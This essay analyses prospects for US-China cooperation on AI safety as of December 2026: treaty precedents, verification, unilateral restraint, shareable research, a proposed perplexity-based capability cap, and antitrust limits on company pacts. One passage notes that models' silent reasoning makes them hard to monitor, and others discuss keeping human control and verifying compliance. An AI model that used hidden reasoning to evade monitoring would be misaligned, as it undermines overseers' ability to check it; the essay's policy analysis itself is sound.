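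Theft and smuggling do more damage to trust. In a spring memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

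Smuggling would be a particular problem for an agreement that counts chips. Inspectors would start with sales records, which would be wrong about smuggled chips. A Chinese company would be unlikely to declare those chips if it could be punished for having them, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty. An amnesty would be sensible but hard for an American politician to defend.

### The case against treaties

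Some critics think governments shouldn't try for more than this. McBride and Thierer argued against AI treaties in 2025, and the best evidence on their side is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined the treaty in the 1970s and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The United States had already given up its own programme and kept its word, so the treaty restrained it while the Soviet Union gained a secret advantage.

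AI looks like a harder case. Biological weapons have no peaceful use, whereas the chips and methods behind a dangerous AI system are much the same as those behind a useful one, so countries would give up more by accepting limits. Diplomacy is also slow. The first American and Soviet drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty date from 1965, and the treaty came into force in 1970. If AI negotiators took as long and defined a dangerous model by today's standards, the definition would be useless by the time they finished. And an agency powerful enough to enforce an AI treaty everywhere could abuse that power.

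But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and treaties with inspectors have done better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in about three years, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, but it had lasted about 30 years and the Americans had noticed the violation.

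The history is therefore a good reason to reject an AI treaty that nobody can check, but not all AI treaties. A critic can reasonably reply that missiles are much easier to count than algorithms, so the main question is whether the inspection methods would work. Research on those methods could help answer it.

### Could coordination be easier than it looks?

Grace, whose April 2026 essay asked what makes coordination so hard, made a related argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed technologies that people have slowed or given up, including human cloning, gene drives and several kinds of genetic engineering. Most of this restraint came about without a powerful world authority. Scientists worried, funders and regulators hesitated, and researchers in one country often followed the norms of another.

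Like Tegmark, she questioned whether the AI race is an arms race, since nobody gains by being first to build uncontrollable AI. If both sides understood this, each could stop out of self-interest, and diplomats would mainly have to spread that understanding.

Most of Grace's examples are easier cases than AI. Governments don't fear that a rival will defeat them by cloning people, and no company was about to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from gene drives. A government may also agree with her about the danger of AI but think its own engineers are careful enough to avoid it.

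Events in September 2026 give her argument some support. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman scaled back his company's development. Altman wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", ABC News reported. People who think the race is inescapable would not have predicted that two close competitors would slow down within weeks of each other without a law requiring it.

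It is harder to tell how much they slowed, and OpenAI still released Astra in November. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. The slowdown shows that leading companies can coordinate more easily than many people assumed, at least for a while. It is much weaker evidence about governments, and the analysts ABC News interviewed thought substantial cooperation between the two countries was unlikely soon.

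### One country goes first

If neither government will sign a treaty, one of them could bind itself first and invite the other to follow. Kokotajlo favours the United States going first, and there are some encouraging precedents from the Cold War. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Eight weeks later, American, Soviet and British ministers signed a treaty banning such tests. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of the short-range nuclear weapons American forces had deployed around the world. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded with similar cuts eight days later.

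The method has also failed. The Soviet Union ended an informal pause in nuclear testing in 1961, and its biological weapons programme grew after President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969.

The difference may lie partly in what each side could detect. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere can be detected from thousands of kilometres away, so neither side had to trust the other to comply. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections those would require. Biological weapons were easy to hide, so the Soviet Union could benefit from American restraint without restraining itself.

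Rules on releasing AI models are fairly easy to check, because anyone can see when a company launches a product and can test it. Rules on training are harder to check, because a company can train a model in secret and use it internally for months. A government that wants others to follow its lead would therefore do better to start with testing before release, even though internal models may be more dangerous.

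Small steps also limit the loss if the other side does nothing. Suppose the United States requires one extra month of safety testing and invites China to require the same. If China ignores the offer, the American lead shrinks from seven months to six, and Congress can drop the rule. If China accepts, both countries test longer and the lead stays at seven months. A 12-month pause on the same terms would put the United States about five months behind if China didn't follow, so no president is likely to offer one.

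Whatever China does, a first step would also help by making American companies treat each other's caution as normal. The main obstacle is in Washington. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Joint research is the next step up from a hotline, and governments worry that it would help their rivals build stronger AI. Bucknall and colleagues, who studied the records of cooperation between the two countries, argue that the danger depends on the kind of research. They ask whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm. The table applies those questions to four kinds of work.

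| Kind of research | What could go wrong | Suitable for rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verifying an agreement | A partner learns about data-centre security or hides a flaw in the equipment | Yes, if each side can examine everything |
| Protocols for testing models and reporting incidents | Very little, if they stay general | Yes |
| Detailed tests for dangerous capabilities | The questions may explain how to build a weapon, and the results show what a model can do | Only the general methods |
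| Alignment training | A method that makes a model obey may also make it more useful | Mostly no, except for work that researchers would publish anyway |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are promising areas for cooperation. For example, a device that records the traffic in and out of a data centre doesn't make any AI model more capable. Such a device also benefits more from joint development than most technology does, because even a perfect one would be useless if only Americans had designed it and Chinese officials suspected a hidden flaw.

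The Cold War experiment on checking nuclear tests is an encouraging example. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, but didn't ratify it for years, largely because of arguments about verification. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. They then agreed on new inspection rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Relations had also improved greatly by then, but the scientists helped by removing one of the politicians' reasons to refuse.

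The work that rivals can most safely share is the kind that would support a later agreement, which is slightly disappointing for people who hope that joint research will align AI. But alignment researchers can also publish their work, which requires no diplomacy. If a laboratory in Montreal or London discovers a safe training method and puts it online, Chinese developers can read it the same day. Governments add more where publication is not enough, as with inspection equipment that both sides must trust.

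### Agreements between companies

Companies could try to do some of this without governments. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

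They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a 10% probability has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a 20% probability has a perplexity of 5. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the idea is the same.) A lower score means better predictions, so the limit would be a minimum score that models may not go below without stronger safeguards.

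Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. This can make a model much better at software engineering without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still race to build more capable models.

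Kaplan's objections are strong, but a cap based on perplexity might slow the growth of the silent reasoning that makes models hard to monitor, because perplexity mostly reflects basic training. A workable agreement would probably combine perplexity with tests of what models can do, and its members would have to let outsiders run the tests.

Two leading companies are debating in public how to measure a limit, which is progress even if this measure is later dropped. The debate also exposes them to legal risk.

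### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to raise prices or restrict supply, and a joint slowdown in AI could look like the second kind of agreement. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on roughly this theory. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing down, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

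In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the problem for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems a reasonable compromise, because companies could get confirmation that they may share test results and safety methods, while an agreement to delay products would still get close scrutiny. Judges have good reason to be suspicious when competitors say that selling less benefits the public, even though the claim can be true.

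A law would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same safety rule are not conspiring with each other. So a company pact may need the government's help for its strongest commitments, even if every member is American.

### What if Chinese companies stay out?

A pact among American developers would help most with the race between them. While it held, the leader could spend several extra months on safety without losing to an American rival. This large benefit would not require China's cooperation.

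A pact among American companies would keep them in front only until a Chinese developer reached the pact's limit, which might take seven months or somewhat longer. The companies would then have to extend the pact to China, lift the limit or accept that they no longer lead. Each member would foresee this and might prepare early, which would weaken the pact from the start.

Chinese companies may be willing to join some safety agreements. Zhipu AI, a developer in Beijing, was one of the 16 companies that signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But promising to publish a safety plan is a much smaller commitment than promising to stop development. An American company also has no good way to check whether a Chinese one has stopped, and the US government would be suspicious of any arrangement that involved sharing technical details. A Chinese company could hardly keep a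 promise to stop if its government wanted it to continue.

Company pacts could therefore replace an agreement between states only if making AI safe takes a few months. If it takes years, the pacts can provide a start and a tested set of measurements that governments could adopt later.

### Which rungs are within reach

| Rung | Prospects as of early December 2026 | What it would add to a well-funded research effort |
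|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Under way | Better tests, and less risk that each side overestimates how fast the other is moving |
| Incident hotline | Agreed, but with no public rules for using it | Protection against mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Joint research | Attainable for verification and protocols | Equipment that both sides trust, ready before they need it |
| Common standards | Possible for testing before release, probably through parallel national rules | A smaller penalty for the developer that uses safe methods |
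| Verified limits | Unlikely under present policies | Time, possibly years |
| A halt | Very unlikely without a severe shock | The most time, but with tight limits on research |

Common standards are the most valuable form of cooperation that the two governments might reach without a large change in their politics. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices could lead to similar national rules without a treaty. If both countries required the same month of tests, neither country's developers would lose ground to the other's. The standard would have to be modest at first, because each government would rely on the other to enforce it.

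Joint work on verification offers the most benefit relative to its political difficulty, and it doesn't require either country to slow down. If a frightening accident made both governments want limits next year, they would have no good way to check compliance, and public alarm might fade before the equipment was ready. A research fund could pay for much of this work now, starting with separate teams in each country that publish their designs and try to break each other's.

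Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably spend most of their time on tariffs. They could make useful progress on AI there just by naming the officials who will answer the incident line and agreeing on a few examples of when to use it.
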